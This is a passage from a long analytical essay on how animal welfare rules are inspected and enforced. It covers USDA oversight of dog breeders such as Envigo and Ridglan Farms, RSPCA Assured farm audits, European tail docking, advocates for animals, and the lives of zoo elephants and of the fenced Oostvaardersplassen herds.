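Eighty per cent of the breeders visited were still breaking at least one rule of the Animal Welfare Act. The violations ranged from missing paperwork to untreated eye disease. In a wider review of records, 29 per cent of inspections were late, and APHIS failed to close 69 per cent of complaints on time.

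The auditors picked breeders partly for their past violations, so the 80 per cent is not a national rate. It does mean that earlier inspections had not made these breeders comply.

In 57 per cent of the routine inspections that the auditors observed, the inspector skipped something, such as the medicines, some of the enclosures or a hands-on examination of enough dogs. At one kennel, two inspectors failed to notice that the dogs had no water. When somebody pointed this out, both agreed that the rules required water, but only one recorded the lack of it in the final report. Inspections may well be worse when no auditor is watching.

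The watchdog blamed the late inspections on scheduling software that miscalculated due dates, and inspectors also said they were short-staffed. Inspections of three breeders were more than a year late. Complaints went unresolved because APHIS had no good system for tracking them and gave them a lower priority than other work. An audit in 2021 had already criticised how APHIS handled complaints, and the government had marked all of that audit's recommendations as closed by 2023. APHIS accepted the new findings and promised to fix the problems by 30 November 2025.

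The watchdog found no fault with how APHIS followed its own penalty procedures. But APHIS can't penalise a breeder for a problem its inspector didn't record, such as a missing water bowl.

### How often somebody has to look

Even a careful inspector sees only what is there on the day. Suppose a farm has a fault that is visible on 5 per cent of days, or about 18 days a year. Perhaps a worker kicks cows when milking runs late. If inspectors come on random days, the chance that they see it at least once is:

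1 − 0.95^(number of visits)

| Visits a year | No notice | No notice, but the inspector overlooks half of what is visible | Notice lets the farmer hide the fault four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 52 | 93% | 73% | 41% |

Four visits a year would miss this fault about four times out of five. Giving notice makes the fault much harder to catch, and if the farmer can always hide it before a visit, even weekly visits will never catch it.

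Lasting faults are easier to catch. Weekly visits are certain to find a drinker that stays broken for 18 days. A stall that is too short for the cows is there every day, so one visit is enough, with or without notice. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues, 2018) points out that a farmer can correct some faults at short notice but can't quickly fatten a thin cow. Yearly inspections are therefore reasonably good at finding bad housing and chronic neglect, but poor at finding occasional cruelty.

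Governments inspect most farms much less than once a year. Finland inspects between 1 and 7 per cent of farms a year for compliance with EU welfare rules. In Britain, the RSPCA cites a report that the state carries out welfare investigations on 3 per cent of farms. If that is the yearly rate, the average farm would wait about 33 years for a visit.

### Hidden cameras and random visits

The RSPCA's subsidiary RSPCA Assured certifies British farms that meet the charity's welfare standards, and shops sell their products under its label. There are about 500 standards for each species, and assessors visit at least once a year. In June 2024 the activist group Animal Rising released footage from 45 farms that it said were members. Food Manufacture's *‘Indefensible’ footage from RSPCA Assured farms* describes chicks dying and dead pigs left for days in dirty sheds. The RSPCA's president, Chris Packham,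 said he felt sick watching the footage.

The RSPCA hired the accountancy firm Crowe to review the scheme. Crowe's report, *RSPCA Assured*, appeared that October and seemed to describe very different conditions. Assessors made unannounced visits to 225 randomly chosen farms and fully assessed 200 of them. Half had no identified breach of the standards, and 93 per cent had fewer than five. Most of the 294 breaches were minor or administrative. Crowe concluded that the scheme was operating effectively.

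Both accounts can be accurate, partly because they concern different farms. Crowe did not visit the farms that Animal Rising had filmed. The RSPCA investigated those itself after working out that 40 of them were members.

| | Filmed farms | Crowe's random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Farms assessed | 40 | 200 |
| Farms with at least one breach | 55% | 50% |
| Average number of breaches | 2.3 | 1.5 |

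The filmed farms look only somewhat worse on these counts. But the RSPCA removed three of the 40 (7.5 per cent) from the scheme and sanctioned nine others. In all of 2023, according to Food Manufacture, it had suspended or removed only 23 members after assessing 3,842 farms (about 0.6 per cent). Either the activists had found unusually bad farms or the footage made the RSPCA stricter than usual. Either way, three farms that turned out to deserve removal had kept their label until the activists filmed them.

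The two investigations also observed farms for different lengths of time. If all 200 of Crowe's farms had the fault from the example above, a single visit to each would find it on only about ten. Hidden cameras running for two weeks on each farm would record it on about half. Campaigners can also publish the worst few minutes of many hours of film.

Some distressing footage shows no breach of standards. If 3 per cent of the chickens in a shed of 30,000 die before slaughter at six weeks, that is an average of about 21 deaths a day. An activist could film dying chicks there on any visit, and an assessor could correctly report that the farm met every standard, though it is harder to excuse leaving dead pigs where they lie for days.

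Because Crowe's visits were unannounced, they did not cover every standard, especially those about records. The scheme did not grade breaches by severity, so an injured pig without treatment and a missing form each counted as one breach. Assessors could not get into a few farms promptly, or at all, and prompt inspection may have mattered most at those farms. But the unannounced visits found about as many breaches as the scheme's planned ones, which is fairly good evidence that farmers were not using advance notice to hide much of what assessors check.

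The RSPCA defends the scheme on the grounds that nobody else is doing this work. Most farmed animals in Britain live in worse conditions, the law protects them poorly, and the RSPCA fears a race to the bottom if it withdraws. Critics call the label "welfare washing", according to The Grocer. PETA UK's *Tell the RSPCA to End Support for Factory Farming!* urges the charity to stop certifying factory farms. Inspections can't settle this disagreement, because they can show that a farm meets the standards but not that the standards are good enough.

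After the review, the RSPCA planned to go from one visit a year to as many as four. In Farmers Weekly's *RSPCA to increase unannounced farm inspections*, the National Pig Association said that unannounced audits remind farmers to keep standards up all year, but that their frequency should depend on risk. Progress has been slower than planned. An impact report covered by Waddell (2025), in *RSPCA Assured unveils new look & refreshed brand*, forecast 14 per cent more visits in 2025 than in 2024. The RSPCA's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) gives a higher figure of 34 per cent more farm visits, and 30 per cent more unannounced ones. Even a 34 per cent increase means only about 1.3 visits for every one before, which would raise the chance of catching the fault in the example from 5 per cent to just under 7.

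Meanwhile, campaigners kept filming at sites in the RSPCA Assured scheme. In December 2024 Animal Rising published footage from slaughterhouses in the scheme. The RSPCA suspended three of them, then expelled one and readmitted the other two with formal warnings, six extra unannounced visits over a year and monthly reports on welfare incidents recorded by their cameras. Viva!'s *Investigation* (2026) presents covert film from a free-range egg farm with the scheme's label.

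A case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to reconcile film with a visit. RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* (2026) says that an investigator reached a pig farm, unannounced, within 24 hours of receiving footage of injured pigs. The pigs there were clean and active and had plenty of straw, though the visit could not show what the straw had looked like the week before. By the scheme's account, the injured pigs were already receiving treatment in a hospital pen when the activists filmed them, and some of the dark marks on them were ink. The film could not show whether a vet had been called. The scheme still gave the farm a formal warning, and the farm's producer group then cancelled its membership.

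### Whether two inspectors would agree

Inspection results also depend on the inspector. Lundmark Hedman and colleagues compared two sets of inspections of Swedish dairy farms from 2010 to 2013, one by government officials and one for the dairy company Arla. Officials found faults in 58 per cent of cases and Arla's inspectors in 51 per cent, but the faults often differed. Officials recorded more dirty cows and overcrowding, while Arla's inspectors recorded more overgrown claws and dirty barns. The two groups worked from different rules, and Arla's inspectors came from an organisation running a campaign on claw health.

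Differences between Arla's 11 inspectors explained 3.1 per cent of the variation in whether a farm had any fault. Lundmark Hedman and colleagues call this limited, but it matters to the farmer. By a rough calculation, an inspector stricter than about five out of six colleagues would find a fault in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for one more lenient than about five out of six. The inspectors differed this much even though Arla had been training them to agree. The team could not measure the same effect among the 76 government inspectors, but suspected that they agreed less, since their backgrounds varied more and their guidelines were sometimes vague.

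The same problem may appear in Finnish inspections. Väärikkälä, Hänninen and Nevas (2019), in *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms*, analysed official reports on 1,546 cattle farms and 362 pig farms. They found that 24 per cent of the cattle farms and 28 per cent of the pig farms broke at least one rule, though officials had chosen most of the farms because they seemed risky. The share of cattle farms with a fault varied between regions, from 12 to 33 per cent, and the weather did not explain the difference.

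Most of the regional differences concerned vaguely worded rules, such as the one requiring an "adequate" lying area, which suggests that inspectors were interpreting them differently. But regions also differed on whether individual calf pens were large enough, which inspectors can measure, so some of the variation is probably real. Grandin, who has trained more than 50 auditors, found that they score consistently only when the criteria are simple. Auditors are more likely to agree on whether a cow fell over than on whether handling was "proper".

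For the same reason, these studies don't show that cattle live worse in Sweden than in Finland. The countries have different rules and count faults differently. Recorded faults can also rise over time without care getting worse. Arla's records of dirty cows, thin cows and unhealthy claws more than doubled in ten years because the company trained its inspectors to look for them, while the requirements stayed the same.

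Swedish officials warned some farmers before inspecting and not others. In the Swedish data, the odds of finding a fault were about twice as high when they had warned the farmer, probably because officials mostly gave notice when they expected difficulties, for example with farmers who tended to be out when inspectors came. Measuring the effect of notice itself would take a trial that gave it at random.

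Finding a fault did not always lead to a repair. Swedish officials closed 30 per cent of their cases while faults remained, sometimes because they trusted the farmer to finish the job and sometimes to make time for worse cases. Arla closed no cases while faults remained. But in 64 per cent of its cases with faults, it followed up by having the farmer sign a certificate that the work was done, a check that depends on the farmer being reliable.

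### Cameras that stay

A camera can record every day, which should solve the problem of rare visits if somebody looks at the recordings. Slaughterhouses in England must have closed-circuit television (CCTV) and keep the footage for 90 days. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), which enforces welfare law in England and Wales, also stations vets in the plants.

The FSA's *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026) records 542 breaches at slaughter, affecting 33,679 of about 1.04 billion animals, or 0.003 per cent. That almost certainly undercounts what went wrong. Even in the American plants that did well under Grandin's audits, 1.4 per cent of cattle needed a second shot in 2003. The two figures measure different things, since most animals in the British total are poultry and a quickly corrected shot may not count as a breach. But a more than 400-fold difference is hard to explain unless vets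 and cameras miss many problems.

Covert film suggests the same. In February 2026 somebody secretly filmed cattle at a kosher slaughterhouse, and the FSA learned of it only in April. Its investigation led to several people being removed or suspended from work with animals. But when the FSA examined all the footage from another incident, in December 2025, it found nothing unlawful inside the slaughterhouse.

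Campaigners are often the only people filming on farms. In November 2026 the Animal Justice Project released film from ten British farms in Arla's assurance schemes. Montague (2026) reports in *Udder disgrace at Morrisons* that an expert who assessed the film for the campaigners counted more than 360 potential breaches. Fifty were cases of lameness, which a routine inspection should be able to find, while others involved kicking, which it would usually miss. Arla halted milk collections over confirmed failings and the supermarket Tesco suspended some farms, according to FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026). Arla and Tesco had the same kind of power that McDonald's used in 1999, but they used it only after the campaigners had filmed the cows.

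Permanent cameras can also stop working. The FSA recorded 47 CCTV failures in slaughterhouses in 2025/26, up from 35 the year before, and its audits found that some plants did not keep their recordings long enough. The partners in one slaughterhouse pleaded guilty to failing to keep the previous 90 days of footage. A court fined each of them £800, which could be less than it would cost a plant to keep footage that showed violations.

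## Enforcing the rules and speaking for the animal

An inspector can record the same fault month after month without anyone correcting it. Inspectors can seldom fine a keeper, cancel a licence or take animals away on their own authority. Someone else has to decide to take these steps, and may have reasons not to.

### Sixty violations at Envigo

Envigo bred beagles for laboratories and kept about 5,000 of them at a site in Cumberland, Virginia. Over ten months from July 2021, USDA inspectors recorded more than 60 violations of the Animal Welfare Act there, over half of them in the most serious categories. Hundreds of dogs died. Faeces built up in overcrowded kennels, some of the food had maggots in it, and staff withheld food from nursing mothers, according to *Assistant Attorney General Todd Kim Remarks on Animal Breeder Pleading Guilty*.

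The inspectors had found the problem, but their superiors took no action against the company. A grand jury later questioned at least two senior officials about this, according to PETA's *Reuters Report* (2023). The department declined to discuss the matter with Reuters during the investigation, but had told two senators that it "worked diligently to improve animal welfare at Envigo".

The Justice Department acted much faster. On 18 May 2022, the first day of a search, officers removed 145 dogs that needed immediate care, according to National Geographic's *Hundreds of beagles have died at a major research animal breeding facility*. The total soon reached 445. The department then went to court, and by September Envigo had surrendered more than 4,000 dogs. The civil settlement that summer included no fine, and the USDA had just renewed Envigo's licence for another year, according to ASPCA's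 *USDA Fails Dogs Yet Again, Allowing Breeders to Break the Law*.

Punishment took two more years. Two Envigo companies pleaded guilty in June 2024, and that October a court fined them $22 million, half of it for polluting a creek. The sentence also included at least three years of probation, an outside monitor and $7 million of improvements, according to the Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Sentenced in Animal Welfare and Water Pollution Crimes*. With other payments, the total came to more than $35 million.

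Envigo had sold nearly 15,000 dogs from the site since 2019 for about $16 million, so the penalty was more than twice its sales. That should deter other breeders if they expect to face it. But a breeder who sees only a one in ten chance of a $35 million penalty faces an expected cost of $3.5 million, and might save more than that by understaffing the kennels.

### Two sets of records at Ridglan Farms

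Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company, held around 3,000 beagles in early 2025. State and federal inspectors' records of it differed greatly. In 2016 state inspectors saw dogs circling, pacing and bouncing off walls, according to *Ridglan Farms Inspection Record*, a compilation of both agencies' findings. In 2024 they found a limping dog with a burst cyst on its paw and, three months later, two dogs with wounds that had already begun to scab. The staff had not noticed these injuries.

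Soffes (2026), in *USDA Says It Held Ridglan Accountable. We Say*, reports that the USDA recorded only four violations in Ridglan's breeding operation between 2014 and 2026 and classed all four as "non-critical". Soffes works for the campaign group Rise for Animals, which reports in *Same USDA Inspector Assigned to Every Ridglan Inspection* that one man prepared all 28 federal inspection records it found. He recorded violations in one of the 24 inspections he did alone and in two of the four he did with colleagues.

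If the three inspections with violations had been spread at random among the 28, the chance that at least two were accompanied would have been less than 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the 28 records came from 15 visits and are not independent. But Humane World for Animals' *Horrible Hundred 2025* (2025) reports split records like Ridglan's at some kennels in Missouri and Ohio, which had numerous state violations and no federal ones over the same period.

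In 2024 two local animal groups and the activist Wayne Hsiung asked a Wisconsin county judge to permit a criminal complaint against Ridglan Farms. A state statute lets a judge do this if the district attorney refuses to bring a complaint and there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime. Ridglan Farms replied in its *Opposition to petition for the filing of a criminal complaint* (2024) that two governments already regulated it and that neither had ever taken enforcement action. After hearing six witnesses, the judge found probable cause and agreed to appoint a special prosecutor to take the case in place of the district attorney (Lanford, 2025).

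A separate complaint by one of the petitioners' members led to a surprise inspection in February 2025. The Madison newspaper Isthmus reported that ten employees told state investigators that staff routinely treated cherry eye, a swollen gland in a dog's eye, by cutting out the gland. Many of those who operated were not vets, and several employees said the dogs got no anaesthetic. Ridglan's lead vet said staff used topical anaesthetic drops, as in human cataract surgery. The state replied that the drops numb the surface of the eye but not the gland.

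### How many violations

Reports of the number of state violations at Ridglan range from nine to nearly 500. Isthmus reported that the state listed nine kinds of fault after its 2024 inspections. A video headline from CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* gives "nearly 500". The best-documented figure is 311, because Rise for Animals' *Urgent Request for USDA Action Regarding Ridglan Farms’ Documented Violations* (2025) attaches the state's itemised complaint.

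Wisconsin counts each mistreated animal as a separate violation. The 311 violations cover 308 dogs that had the eye surgery between 2022 and 2025 and the three injured dogs that staff had overlooked in 2024. Inspectors found those three by looking at dogs and the other 308 in Ridglan's medical records, which the company had never hidden.

The state proposed to settle for $55,148.50, or about $177 per violation including court costs. Paying a vet to anaesthetise a dog and operate properly could easily cost more, so even a breeder certain to be caught might have saved money by breaking the rule. Ridglan refused to pay, and the state referred the case for prosecution, according to WGLR's *Ridglan Farms denies stipulation; case headed to court* (2025).

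### What the prosecutor could do

The special prosecutor was Tim Gruenke, the district attorney of another county, who also took over the state's case. His *Report of Special Prosecutor* gives no number of violations. In it, he concluded that he could charge Ridglan with a felony for the eye surgeries, but not for anything else. The only eyewitness to the cutting of dogs' vocal cords had left in 2010, and Gruenke found no evidence of it recent enough to prosecute. Ridglan had corrected the faults in its shelters. Gruenke also doubted that a handful of injured dogs proved much about a farm of that size.

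The clean federal record made his case harder. Gruenke accepted that USDA inspectors were short of resources, but thought a jury would expect them to have noticed criminal conditions. He also worried about punishing a company for something it had done in full view of inspectors who never warned it. An inspector who overlooks a fault can therefore make it harder for others to correct it later.

Gruenke could not seize Ridglan's dogs or order the company to close. In October 2025 he agreed not to prosecute if Ridglan stopped breeding dogs for sale by July 2026, though it could still breed them for its own research. He preferred this to a trial that Ridglan might win by arguing that cruelty law exempts research, or that the judge had no power to appoint him.

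The rest of the business closed for other reasons. Some customers had left after reading the judge's order. In March 2026 activists broke in and took 30 dogs, and in April police used tear gas on a larger group. Big Dog Ranch Rescue, a Florida charity, bought about 1,500 dogs that month and in June agreed with Ridglan on a permanent closure, according to ABC7's *Wisconsin beagle research facility that drew protests is closing* (2026). Ridglan denied mistreating animals and described the dogs as happy and healthy. The last dogs left in August, and more than 2,100 had left since 1 May, according to Polcyn's *Ridglan Farms beagles* (2026).

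The lead vet at Ridglan Farms permanently lost his Wisconsin licence in July, according to *Ridglan Farms lead veterinarian 'permanently revoked'* (Polcyn, 2026). In March 2025, the state board had declined to suspend the licence and restricted the surgeries instead.

The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said that USDA action had led to the closure, citing a threat to end Ridglan's federal licence unless the company gave it up by 1 July 2026. The threat may have added some pressure, but Ridglan had already agreed to give up its state licence by the same date. The state case, the petitioners and the charity's money probably mattered more.

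### Fines after Jarkesy

The USDA is also less sure that it can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine a man for securities fraud through an in-house judge, because the Constitution entitled him to a jury. The USDA had imposed fines under the Animal Welfare Act in much the same way, so a breeder can now make the same objection.

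The objection might fail. The court kept an exception for some duties Congress created that had no equivalent in older judge-made law. Judge-made law already covered fraud, but a duty to give kennelled dogs enough space could fall within the exception. Until a court decides, the department risks losing whenever it tries to impose a fine that a breeder contests. It can still accept a payment that a breeder agrees to, suspend or revoke a licence, or ask the Justice Department to go to court.

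Even before Jarkesy, fines were often small and slow. Rise for Animals describes a chinchilla dealer with 213 recorded violations. The USDA took more than four years to file a complaint, and a hearing took another three. The judge revoked his licence and fined him $18,000, about $85 per violation. The loss of fines may matter more for laboratories, which register with the USDA and so have no licence to revoke.

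### When enforcement is optional

In September 2026 the USDA announced a tougher approach to companion animal welfare (WTAQ, *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare*, 2026). It plans to propose stronger standards for dogs in 2027 and to check within six months whether breeders who gave up their licences are still trading. It has also set up a unit to find unlicensed breeders. For 2026 it lists 15 official warnings, eight licences denied or terminated, six suspended and five revoked, but no fines. It says this more than doubled enforcement compared with past years.

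There were more than 2,000 inspections of dog breeders and dealers, or about 60 for each of those 34 actions. On 6 October Rollins said that earlier administrations would inspect, perhaps issue a fine, and leave, but "those days are over".

Later that month, government lawyers argued in court that the Act does not require the department to enforce it. The Cherokee Chronicle Times' *U.S. Department of Agriculture argues it's not required to enforce Animal Welfare* describes the case, which the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) brought in 2024. The ASPCA says the USDA kept renewing an Iowa breeder's licence despite his violations, and licensed associates who helped him sell puppies. Within days of cancelling his licence in 2025, the USDA licensed someone else at the same address. The USDA replies that the new licensee met the criteria, that the associates no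 longer hold licences, and that it has no policy of non-enforcement.

The department's legal argument is fairly strong. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally let an agency decide whom to pursue, since its staff is limited. The court left open what should happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. The ASPCA therefore has to show a general policy, not just a few bad decisions.

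Rollins could mean what she said, and her lawyers could still be right about the law. In that case, the tougher approach would last only as long as the people in charge want it, because less willing officials could follow the same procedures correctly and still penalise very few people.

Enforcement also depends on what inspectors are told to record. ASPCA's *USDA Enforcement* reports that the USDA has told inspectors to leave some veterinary problems off their reports, including serious ones if certain conditions are met. Publicity seems to help. Humane World for Animals' *USDA has cracked down on 9 puppy mills* reports that the USDA acted against nine dealers within 30 days of their appearance in the group's 2026 report, though it may already have been preparing some of those cases.

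### Why most European pigs lose their tails

European governments have left a rule about cutting pigs' tails largely unenforced for decades. Pigs that are crowded, unwell or short of things to root in sometimes bite each other's tails. Farmers prevent this by cutting off part of the tail in the first days of life, usually without pain relief.

EU law has banned routine tail docking of pigs since the 1990s. A farmer may dock only if tail biting has already injured pigs, and only after trying to fix the conditions that cause it. Pigs must also have permanent access to enough straw, hay or similar material to investigate and manipulate. Yet a survey of veterinary organisations in 24 European countries, published in 2018, estimated that about 77 per cent of pigs were docked.

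One reason is that docking reduces tail damage. In a Danish trial that Larsen and colleagues published in 2018, pens of undocked pigs had about four times the risk of tail damage of pens of docked pigs, and pens without straw had about twice the risk of pens with it. A farmer who stops docking and changes nothing else will probably see more bitten pigs. Straw costs money and can block the drains under slatted floors, and a new floor costs far more.

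The exception is also easy to use. Many farms can show some past tail biting, and inspectors find it hard to prove that a farmer has not tried hard enough to prevent it. Breeders often dock piglets before selling them to fattening farms, sometimes in another country, where the biting takes place. The buyer wants docked pigs, and the breeder cannot improve the buyer's pens. Governments have little reason to act alone if doing so would drive production abroad, and the European Commission has mostly relied on audits and national action plans instead of taking countries to court.

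Sweden banned tail docking in 1988 and Finland in 2003, except for medical treatment. A short tail on a healthy pig is therefore suspicious in itself, and an inspector does not have to judge whether the farmer tried hard enough to avoid docking. The ban also removes an easy way to hide bad housing. Both countries require roughly 0.9 square metres or more for a pig of about 100 kilograms, compared with the EU minimum of 0.65, and restrict fully slatted floors. Finnish farms commonly use long troughs so that pigs can eat at the same time without fighting over food.

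Pigs in both countries still bite each other's tails, and close examination at slaughterhouses finds more injuries than routine meat inspection does. But farmers there raise pigs with whole tails commercially, so it is hard to argue that docking is unavoidable, though easier to argue that ending it costs money. Swedish shops also sell pork from Denmark, where farmers routinely dock tails.

### People who speak for animals

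If officials can choose not to enforce the law, an animal needs someone who can make them act or embarrass them for not acting. People have tried several ways to put someone in that role.

| Advocate | Who appoints them | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich's animal advocate (1992–2010) | The cantonal government | Access to case files, and a review of a verdict or sentence |
| UK Animal Sentience Committee | A government minister | A written response to Parliament |
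| Lawyers for captive elephants | Campaign groups | A ruling on whether the elephant can bring a case |
| Wisconsin petitioners | Themselves | A judge's decision on whether to allow a prosecution |
| Undercover investigators | Campaign groups | Nothing |

Zurich's advocate was a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cruelty cases. The last advocate, Antoine Goetschel, handled up to about 200 cases a year. He could appeal if a prosecutor dropped a case or a sentence seemed too light, so he could act without a public scandal. He also lost a case against an angler who had spent about ten minutes landing a pike. In March 2010, 70.5 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such an advocate in every canton. Opponents argued that existing laws and officials were enough. Zurich abolished its own post at the end of that year and gave the role to its veterinary office.

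The UK committee, created by a 2022 law, examines whether ministers gave "all due regard" to animals' welfare when they made a policy. The minister responsible must respond to its reports within three months, but the department may then keep the policy unchanged. The minister who appoints the committee's members belongs to the government they criticise.

Lawyers for elephants have asked for much more. In the United States, the Nonhuman Rights Project sought habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, for an elephant named Happy at the Bronx Zoo. New York's highest court refused 5–2 in 2022, ruling that the remedy is for human beings. Colorado's supreme court unanimously refused the same request for five elephants in 2025. But in Pakistan, the Islamabad High Court ordered the city's zoo in 2020 to release Kaavan, an elephant who had lived alone for years, and he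 was flown to a sanctuary in Cambodia. Few judges have been willing to make such a ruling, though it can transform one animal's life.

The Wisconsin petition at least made the authorities look at the evidence, but it succeeded partly because of which judge heard it. In 2010 another judge appointed a special prosecutor to investigate researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the prosecutor found no violation, according to Isthmus. In Ehlke (2023), a judge in the same county as Lanford dismissed a similar petition even while assuming there was probable cause.

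Undercover investigators have no legal power, but they can see what happens when no inspector is there. A PETA investigator worked inside Envigo in 2021 and documented repeated abuse, according to Plant Based News' *360 Beagle Puppies Bred For Experiments Found Dead At USDA-Monitored Facility*. USDA inspectors also found violations that year, but the investigator's film made the case hard to ignore.

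Several US states have passed what critics call "ag-gag" laws, which punish people for filming on farms without permission or for lying to get a job there. Courts struck down Utah's law in 2017 and much of Kansas's in 2021, on free-speech grounds, but a federal appeals court has upheld parts of Iowa's. Farmers reasonably object to strangers who get in by deception, and a film can mislead. But these laws also deter employees who have seen real abuse from filming it, on farms the state may not visit for years.

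Taking animals carries a much higher legal risk than filming them. Prosecutors charged 47 people over the March break-in at Ridglan (Polcyn and Mandella, 2026, *Prosecutors charge 47 people in March 'open rescue' of Ridglan Farms beagles*). In November a judge barred the four activists facing the most serious charges from arguing that their actions were legal (Rickert, 2026, *Animal rights activists can’t argue their Ridglan Farms efforts were legal*). Ridglan also sued Dane4Dogs, one of the groups that petitioned the judge, partly for urging Ridglan's customers to leave. A court dismissed that suit because the Constitution protects such speech (IB Madison, *Court dismisses Ridglan Farms lawsuit*).

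## Deciding whether to leave wild animals alone

Leaving a wild animal alone is a decision that takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand what the animal needs. It also avoids most of the work that inspectors, prosecutors and advocates do because people control so many animals' lives. Researchers have measured some of the results of leaving animals alone.

### Elephants in zoos, a national park and timber camps

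The best-known evidence for leaving animals alone comes from elephants. Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, compared 786 females kept in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with 1,089 African females in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, and 2,905 Asian females working for Burma's state logging company.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
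| African, born in a zoo | 16.9 years |
| African, in Amboseli | 35.9 years |
| African, in Amboseli, leaving out deaths caused by people | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in a zoo | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in a timber camp | 41.7 years |

In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42 per cent chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83 per cent in the timber camps.

The figure of 16.9 years is uncertain because few African elephants had been born in zoos. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, a longer manuscript by the same team, gives a more reliable comparison. African females born in the wild and taken to zoos lived about half as long as Amboseli females that people did not kill.

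The timber elephants are captive working animals, though their owners usually let them forage in the forest at night. Their longer lives therefore suggest that something about zoos was harmful, rather than human control in general. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress and obesity. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos raised its risk of death for about four years. Asian elephants born in zoos also died younger as adults than those born in the wild and imported, typically at the age of three, so some of the damage probably happened before birth or in infancy.

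Timber camps have harmed elephants too. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* finds that capture from the wild shortens elephants' lives. This evidence most strongly supports not catching more of them.

Zoo elephants now live longer than they used to. A study led by the Zoological Society of London (2026) compared records from 1960 to 1992 with records from 1992 to 2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21 per cent for females and 44 per cent for males. Survival in zoos now matches or exceeds that in Amboseli, in another Kenyan population and in the Burmese camps. But *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* finds that zoo elephants now survive better than some populations elsewhere and worse than others.

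ZSL keeps elephants, and its critic Chris Lewis works for Born Free, which wants British zoos to stop keeping them. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objects that the 2026 study counts wild elephants killed by people, which makes zoos look better. He also points out that zoo calves are less likely than wild or timber-camp calves to reach the age of one, except among African males.

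Which deaths to count depends on the question. Someone asking whether zoo life damages elephants should leave out wild elephants killed by people, but someone deciding whether a particular elephant would live longer in Kenya has to include them, because people could kill that elephant too. In the 2008 data, including these deaths lowered the Amboseli median lifespan by 20 years.

A longer life may also not be a good one. Lewis cites a 2021 report in which a third of elephants in British zoos performed repetitive behaviours known as stereotypies and 74 per cent had foot problems.

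Elephants are unusual in not living longer in zoos. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, found that 84 per cent of the more than 50 mammal species they studied generally lived longer in zoos than in the wild. King penguins in zoos reach a median age of nearly 21, compared with 13.5 in the wild, according to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, although their bodies seem to age faster in zoos. Lifespan is therefore a poor general argument for leaving animals alone, though it is a better one for elephants and perhaps for the wide-ranging carnivores that pace in zoos.

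### Hunger behind a fence

At the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve near Almere, people left large animals alone inside a fence. Theunissen (2019) writes in *The Oostvaardersplassen Fiasco* that the biologist Frans Vera thought grazing herds had kept much of prehistoric Europe open, and that the reserve offered a chance to test this. Managers brought in 32 Heck cattle, 18 Konik horses and 52 red deer between 1983 and 1992. The reserve had no large predators, and by late 2017 the herds had grown from these 102 animals to about 5,230.

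The following winter was mostly mild, with a cold spell in February and March. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018), in *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, report that 3,226 animals died between December and April. That was 68 per cent of the deer, 44 per cent of the horses and 33 per cent of the cattle. Rangers shot 89 per cent of the animals that died, nearly always because they were in poor condition. Shooting them shortened their deaths but came too late to spare them the hunger. From March, staff also put out 600 tonnes of hay, which the deer used less than the cattle and horses.

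People had argued for decades about whether these animals were wild. In 1996 the Council on Animal Affairs, which advised the Dutch government, said they were kept animals because they could not leave when food ran short, so the managers had to feed them. The ministry called them wild but accepted that rangers should shoot dying animals to prevent needless suffering. In 2010 an expert commission added that populations of grazing animals crash in large unfenced areas too.

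The commission was probably right about crashes, but that does not answer the council. A hungry deer on an open plain can leave to look for food, but people had fenced the Oostvaardersplassen. They had also chosen the species and a site with very fertile soil, where herds grow fast in good years. After the 2008 recession, the government dropped plans to connect the reserve to other land. Calling the animals wild was therefore mainly a decision about what the managers owed them.

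The law did not consistently treat the cattle as wild either, although they were considered too wild to feed every winter. They descend from domestic breeds and, like livestock, may be moved alive to another area only if they are registered and their origin is known. These cattle did not meet those requirements, according to Provincie Flevoland's *Presentatie De Oostvaardersplassen Statencommissie Ruimte Natuur en Duurzaamheid 12 juli 2023* (2023).

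The managers also had warnings beforehand. Many animals starved in 2005 and again in 2010, and the 2010 commission urged the forestry service to plan for a large crash. Theunissen writes that the service ignored this advice. He thinks the experts may have half believed that nature would prevent such a crash.

The ecologist Maurice Hoffmann defends the old policy in *On the spot expert appraisal of the De Oostvaardersplassen Nature Reserve (Netherlands)* (2019), arguing that herds could not live truly free, with family ties and plenty of open space, without deaths in winter. A mare there had the grazing and company that the stabled mare described earlier lacked. But the policy was also failing to meet its own aims. The herds had stripped the reserve of shrubs and trees, and some of its most valuable birds were disappearing.

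In April 2018 an advisory committee, the Commissie Van Geel (2018), recommended cutting the Oostvaardersplassen herds to about 1,100 animals and then keeping them below 1,500. The province adopted a new policy that July. After judges rejected a challenge from three nature organisations, rangers began shooting some 1,830 more deer, according to DutchNews' *Over half the Oostvaardersplassen deer now shot, 900 to go* (2019). The province thought that moving the deer would be too stressful for them, and in 2020 it rejected contraception.

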